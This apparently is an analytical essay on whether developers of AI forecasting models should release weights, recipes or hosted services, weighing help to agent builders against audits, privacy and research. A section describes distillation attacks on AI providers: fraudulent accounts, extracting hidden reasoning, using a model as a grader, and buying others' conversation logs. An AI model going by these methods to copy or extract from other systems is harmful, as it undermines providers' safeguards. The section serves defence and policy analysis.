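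Publication saves money for teams that would otherwise have built their own data pipeline and run their own experiments. The estimate below is rough arithmetic based on OpenForecaster. The middle and high cases use the GPU-hours and data costs its developers reported, excluding the final training run, which a new team would still have to do. All other inputs are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
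|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours of experiments avoided | 5,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2 | $2.50 | $3 |
| Data and test questions | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Staff time avoided | 1 month at $10,000 | 6 months at $15,000 | 12 months at $20,000 |
| Total cost avoided | $20,000 | $140,500 | $300,000 |
| Share that no other release would have saved | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Saving per team due to this release | $5,000 | $70,250 | $300,000 |

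The break-even number of teams, *N*, is the number at which their combined savings equal the API fee:

*N* = API fee ÷ saving per team

In the middle case, $1,000,000 ÷ $70,250 = 14.2, so the savings exceed one year's fee once 15 teams use the release. The number changes a lot with the size of the bill:

| Annual API fee | Low saving | Middle saving | High saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20 teams | 2 teams | 1 team |
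| $1 million | 200 teams | 15 teams | 4 teams |
| $10 million | 2,000 teams | 143 teams | 34 teams |

Each team saves the money once, but the developer would pay the fee every year. Over three years, the number of teams needed to match a $1 million annual fee rises to 43 in the middle case. Automation would also raise the number. If coding agents cut the staff time from six months to one, the saving per team falls to $32,750, and matching one year's fee takes 31 teams.

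The AlphaBet team has clearly used OpenForecaster this way, but nobody knows how many teams have in total. Fifteen is plausible but undocumented. For a developer with a $100,000 bill, two teams would be enough in the middle case.

### What the dollar comparison leaves out

A laboratory's revenue is a poor measure of what it spends on agents. OpenAI's costs are about twice its revenue and investors cover the difference, so losing a $1 million customer might not reduce its research at all. But revenue also helps attract investors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. If investors applied that ratio mechanically, a $1 million customer would add $25 million to the valuation. OpenAI would receive only the part it raised by selling shares, but that could still be more than the customer paid.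 The calculation also leaves out the value of the customer's data.

Dollars saved are no better as a measure of progress in agents. Some teams will build forecasters that never become part of an agent, and gains in forecasting may not carry over to other agent tasks. A more general version of the formula allows for these differences:

*N* = (API fee × *a*) ÷ (saving per team × *b*)

Here *a* is the progress in agents that a dollar of laboratory revenue produces, and *b* is the progress produced by a dollar that a team saves by using the release. If *a* and *b* are equal, the middle case still gives 15 teams. If *a* is five times *b*, it gives 72.

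The savings can also understate a release's effect. A team that could never have afforded the experiments saves no money, but it gains an ability it didn't have. A frontier laboratory would save about as much as any other team, but it could apply the recipe to a far stronger model.

Comparing time instead of money also gives an ambiguous answer. A $1 million fee pays for about six minutes of OpenAI's operations, while the release may let a small team finish its agent six months sooner. But the small team's agent is probably much less capable than OpenAI's. To a developer worried mainly about the most capable agents, it matters most whether a frontier laboratory adopts the recipe. The months saved by small teams matter more to a developer worried about how many people can build capable agents.

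## Closed distribution of the fine-tuned weights

A developer who doesn't want to help agent builders can choose closed distribution, which lets people use a fine-tuned model while its weights stay private. Several other arrangements between publishing everything and keeping the whole project secret share more or less than this.

### Between publication and secrecy

The arrangements differ in which kinds of reuse they leave open:

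| What the developer shares | Calling the model as a component | Further training and merging | Learning from its reasoning traces | Repeating the recipe on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights without the recipe | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Recipe without the weights | Only after repeating the training | Only after repeating the training | Only after repeating the training | Open |
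| Hosted service | Open, on the provider's terms | Closed | Limited to what the service shows | Closed |
| Licensed copies for chosen institutions | Licensees only | Licensees only, if the license allows it | Licensees only | Closed |
| Everything, after a delay | Closed until the release | Closed until the release | Closed until the release | Closed until the release |

If only the weights are published, agent builders have everything they need for now, but they will have to find another training recipe to fine-tune a better base model when one arrives. In forecasting this is easy, because several recipes are already public.

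Withholding the weights protects little if the recipe is public and the training is cheap. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, repeating OpenForecaster's final run would cost about $2,500. Repeating DR Tulu's would cost about $67,500, which would stop most hobbyists but few companies.

A hosted service doesn't release the weights, so nobody else can merge the model or train it further. A purchasing agent could still pay the service for a probability as easily as it could run OpenForecaster. The provider can forbid use by agents in its terms, but a request from an agent looks much like a request from any other program. Limits on the number of requests are easier to enforce, and the provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

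Licensed copies let a university or government department run the model on its own machines. If one copy leaks, the weights are in effect public. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) stress in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer can't undo an open release or make users install a corrected version. Licensing therefore works best with a few recipients who would suffer if they broke the agreement.

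Delaying release works well for the weights and the dataset because they become outdated quickly, so waiting a year could achieve much of what permanent secrecy would. A question generator or reward will still be useful after a year, so delaying its release only postpones its use.

Seger and colleagues recommend considering staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. A forecasting developer could start with a hosted service, test whether the fine-tune improves agents, and publish the weights only if it doesn't. Seger and colleagues also call for standards on when to release each component of a model, since the risks depend on which components are released together.

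### What Mantic kept private

Mantic's forecasting model is a useful example because the company described its training in detail. Its March 2026 post for Thinking Machines links to the test questions but offers no download of the weights, training questions or research system.

| Part | What Mantic made public | What an agent builder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its name, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI publishes | Nothing |
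| Training method | The algorithm, the reward, groups of 8 answers and batches of 64 | The learning rate and some other settings |
| Training questions | Their approximate number, form and dates, and two papers with similar methods | About 10,000 questions |
| Test questions | The full list | Nothing |
| Research system and forecasting tools | An outline | Working versions of both |
| Trained weights | Test results | A training run |

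An agent builder can learn from the post alone that training on forecasting questions clearly improved a large open model, so the method is worth trying on models much bigger than OpenForecaster. The post also shows that the Brier score gave steadier training than the log score, and that batches larger than 64 tended to make training unstable.

Mantic also notes that open-source training packages often use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights, and that the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The usual correction multiplies each advantage by the updating program's probability divided by the generating program's. If the updating program gives a piece of text a probability of 30% and the generating program gave it 25%, the advantage is multiplied by 1.2. A team that doesn't know about this mismatch could spend weeks looking for the cause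 of an unstable run.

The outline of the forecasting tools is also informative. Instead of stating one probability, the model describes several scenarios for when an event might happen and gives each a weight. Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by July. The model gives a 30% weight to a scenario in which talks go well, with an 80% chance of a ceasefire by then, and a 70% weight to one in which they stall, with a 10% chance. The forecast is

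0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

A competent team could build a similar fine-tuned model in a few days. The research system would be harder to copy, and it seems to matter more than the training. The trained model without research and tools never did as well as the untrained model with them. Mantic also gives its system specialized, paywalled datasets, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

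Keeping the training questions private makes Mantic's result harder to check. The training questions cover August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. Mantic reports that the model had not seen the test questions, but a training question from late 2025 could reveal the outcome of an event in the test. The effect may be small, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, not directly on the news it is given. Outsiders can't look for overlaps between the two sets because they have only the test questions.

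### A private model that still depends on other companies

Mantic trained its model with Tinker, a service that runs the training on Thinking Machines' computers. Thinking Machines also develops its own AI models, and CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) lists the company among Mantic's investors. A developer who uses Tinker to avoid paying one AI company therefore still pays Thinking Machines and sends it the training data.

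According to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, customers can download the weights they have trained, so they could run the model outside Tinker. They would still need Tinker or a replacement to train a new version.

CNA describes Mantic's business as specializing frontier models from other laboratories. In the post, the best combination of five forecasts used two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The fine-tuned model was valuable in that combination because it made different mistakes from the others, and only Grok 4 was harder to replace. A company that used this combination would keep its own weights private but still buy three of every five forecasts from frontier APIs.

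### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights private does not completely protect what the model has learned. Anyone with access to the service can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but leading laboratories forbid outsiders from using it to build competitors.

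Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that together collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese companies MiniMax (more than 13 million exchanges), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). The main targets included tool use, coding and the reasoning that agents rely on. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so it could use Claude as a reward model as well as a source of examples.

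In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation*, China's commerce ministry denied this and said US companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. Anthropic bases its attributions on account and network records that outsiders can't inspect.

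To defend against unauthorized distillation, providers look for unusual usage patterns, check who their customers are and share information about suspicious accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for such distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

Providers also hide the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, beginning in July 2026, to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published that November, reports that simulated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's updated ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measured only how well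 the safeguards protect reasoning, not ordinary answers.

Hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. In an OpenAI study of cybersecurity skills, models trained on another model's exact reasoning generally did better than those trained on summaries of it. Summaries and answers can still be used for training, though. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some copiers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, so copiers don't always need accounts of their own.

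### Whether a small forecasting service faces the same threat

A campaign on that scale would be obvious to a small provider. A forecasting service with 50 customers who each ask 20 questions a day handles 1,000 questions a day. The smallest campaign Anthropic described would equal five months of that traffic.

However, copying one narrow skill takes much less data. The s1-32B team used 1,000 examples to improve its model's mathematical reasoning, and the OpenForecaster team used 10,000 forecasts in its imitation experiment. A customer asking 20 questions a day would collect 1,000 answers in 50 days and 10,000 in about 16 months, without using the service more than other customers do. Google has reported attempts to clone Gemini that used thousands of prompts, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

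A service that returns only a probability doesn't reveal its reasoning, but a customer can still train another model to match its probabilities. Levy trained a small model to match Polymarket's prices on 512 questions. At 20 questions a day, a customer would collect that many forecasts in less than a month.

The strongest protection for a closed forecaster may be that others have little reason to copy it. News events provide correct answers for free and are cheap to turn into training questions, and prediction markets publish their prices. Copying is more attractive when a service covers subjects without a market or uses private data. But if a service bases a 70% forecast on a paywalled shipping dataset, an imitator who sees only the question and the forecast can't learn how to find that evidence next time.

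A small provider can't match OpenAI's monitoring, but it can know every customer by name, limit their requests and forbid them by contract from training on its answers. One recommendation from the US agencies, to subtly alter responses to suspected copiers, suits forecasting badly. A customer who acts on any forecast above 40% will make the wrong decision if the provider mistakes them for a copier and changes a forecast from 30% to 50%.

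### What users lose when the weights are private

Seger and colleagues examine three arguments for open models: outsiders can evaluate them, progress on beneficial uses is faster, and control over AI is less concentrated. They argue that developers could get some of the same benefits by giving researchers and auditors special access, organizing secure collaborations, and involving more people in decisions about AI, though they acknowledge that these alternatives have shortcomings.

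They argue for restricting access to highly capable models that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, but they consider open release beneficial overall in most cases so far. A small forecasting model doesn't pose that danger, so its developer needs a separate reason to keep it private, such as the possible help to agents.

The benefit to research is the hardest to separate from the help to agent builders. Chandak and colleagues published OpenForecaster to make research on forecasting with language models broadly accessible, and the AlphaBet team used the release to build a better forecasting agent. That reuse is a research benefit, but a developer who wants to avoid helping agents would also see it as a harm. A secure collaboration would let the developer choose the researchers, but not control how others use the results once the researchers publish them.

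Running a model privately matters most to people with sensitive questions. If a health ministry asks a hosted service whether a drug supplier will go bankrupt, the provider learns that the ministry is worried. A contract can require the provider to delete questions, but the ministry has to trust that it does. With OpenForecaster and a local news archive, the ministry can keep the question on its own computers. A licensed copy of a closed model would also allow this, but the developer would have to give the weights to another institution.

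A model with open weights can also outlive the organization that made it. Featherless, a separate company, already hosts OpenForecaster, and any user can keep a copy. Users of a model available only through its provider have no such backup. Escrow is one remedy: a third party holds the weights and gives them to customers if the provider fails. The agreement would need to cover the research system too.

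The richest users may also get access to closed forecasters first. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen, says that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. He expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, which would leave little for small investors without expensive tools. The public sector can get access too, since Mantic has worked for the British government as well as trading customers.

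A forecasting company can share many of the benefits of its model without sharing the model itself. If it publishes its probability that a disease will spread to a new country, every health ministry can use the number. This works for questions that many people have in common, but it wouldn't work for DR Tulu, whose users each need a report on a different subject.

### The argument over open tools for thinking

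An undated forum post, *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, makes a different case for openness. Its author was building software that helps people read, write and think with a language model, and wanted to know whether sharing the code would reduce existential risk.

The author thinks poor interfaces hide how much people can already do with AI, so public debate falls behind what the technology can do. The post expresses the lag as

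discourse lag = model capability × (amplification with the best interface − amplification with the current interface)

Amplification here means how much the interface adds to what a person and a model can do together. If the best possible interface multiplies a model's usefulness by five and the current one doubles it, most people judge the model by less than half of what it could do. The author believes sharing better tools would close the gap and make it easier to persuade governments and funders to take the danger seriously. The tools would also help AI safety work, which the author describes as mostly reading and writing, more than they would help build more powerful AI, which is mostly programming and experiments.

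The author tried the argument on Claude, which objected that people who see what AI can do might decide to build more of it. Many researchers who accept the danger still work on making AI more powerful. The author couldn't find a good answer.

A commenter, whom the author addresses as Tamsin Leake, made a similar objection. She leaned toward thinking that "wow, AI is powerful" would inspire more people to build AI than to fear it, and one sufficiently capable builder could cause a disaster. She would prefer that people working on safety had better access to such tools than everyone else.

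The author replied that the tool only improves communication between a person and an existing model. He or she added that people will discover what AI can do anyway, and that a sudden discovery would leave them no chance to prepare. Leake answered that her argument covers anything that helps people build dangerous AI. She agreed that the discovery is inevitable but thought delaying it would give people more time to make AI safe.

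The exchange changed the author's mind on some points. Good tools let people experiment, which can lead to discoveries nobody planned. The author's example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. It began with people experimenting with prompts and years later influenced the training of o1. The author ended up suspecting that people should share a tool's code only if the tool overwhelmingly favors safety work, but called the question too difficult to settle.

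The two benefits in dispute are partly separable in forecasting, because a developer can reduce the lag in public debate by entering tournaments, without giving agent builders the weights. In early September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. Newspapers reported the result, so the public learned what AI forecasters can do even though Mantic, which came second, had not published its model. Leake's objection would still apply, because a widely reported success can also encourage other companies to build forecasters.

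The selective access she prefers resembles licensing copies of the model. It would help only if the developer chose the recipients well and they didn't share the model. If the developer sold to the highest bidders, the model would go to hedge funds instead.

### Whether audits and tournaments can replace open weights

Forecasting is one of the easier skills to judge without a model's weights, because people can eventually compare forecasts with what happened. Metaculus (2026) does this through FutureEval, which scores AI forecasts on questions that nobody can answer yet. Metaculus also runs tournaments for complete forecasting systems, with $175,000 in prizes a year.

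Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that Metaculus's graph of AI progress covers only general models such as GPT and Claude, not systems built for forecasting. A company like Mantic therefore has to enter the tournaments to get a public score. CNA reports that Mantic entered the 2026 Metaculus Cup and beat every human contestant.

A rank can be misleading when competitors answer different numbers of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that ranked 23rd among 539 people in the fall 2025 Cup. It also ranked 23rd among the 42 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, slightly below the middle. Most of the people it beat had answered fewer questions, so its high overall rank came partly from answering more of them.

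One tournament also has too few questions to check calibration in detail. Suppose a system gives 20 events an 80% chance and 13 of them happen. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly about 9% of the time if the events are independent. If 130 out of 200 events happened, the shortfall would be very unlikely to be chance. Small samples are a particular problem for a company whose customers may care about a single field, such as drug approvals, because a tournament has only a handful of questions in it.

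With open weights, an evaluator can get a larger sample quickly by asking about past events and supplying only news from before they happened. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that this is difficult with closed systems that do their own searching. Users can't limit those searches to news from before a chosen date, so they have to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. The provider could solve this by giving auditors a version without search and letting them supply the news articles. Auditors would also need to know when the model's training data ends, or they might test it on events covered in that data.

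Bias is harder to detect from a tournament score. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on the past might consistently underestimate economic growth in historically marginalized regions, which could discourage investment there. An auditor could ask the same question about several countries where the evidence is similar and compare the answers, or check whether the probabilities the model gives for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. These checks require thousands of questions but not access to the weights, so the provider only has to lift its usual limits.

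Some checks require more than access to the model. An auditor would need Mantic's training questions to find out whether they revealed any test answers. To confirm that customers get the model that passed the audit, the auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and check it again without warning. The provider would have to agree to both checks.

Lee and colleagues also suggest letting users browse a system's past forecasts. A complete public record would help a customer more than a single rank, because a customer interested in elections could look only at the election forecasts. For this to work, the system has to record each forecast before the outcome is known, and the provider must not remove the forecasts that failed. A tournament organizer or auditor could hold the record.

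If the provider cooperates, audits and live scoring can therefore replace open weights for most checks of accuracy and calibration, and for many checks of bias. Researchers who want to examine how the model reaches its forecasts, or test how further training changes it, still need the weights or permission to work on the provider's machines. An audit covers only one version of the model, so the provider would have to pay for another after each major update.
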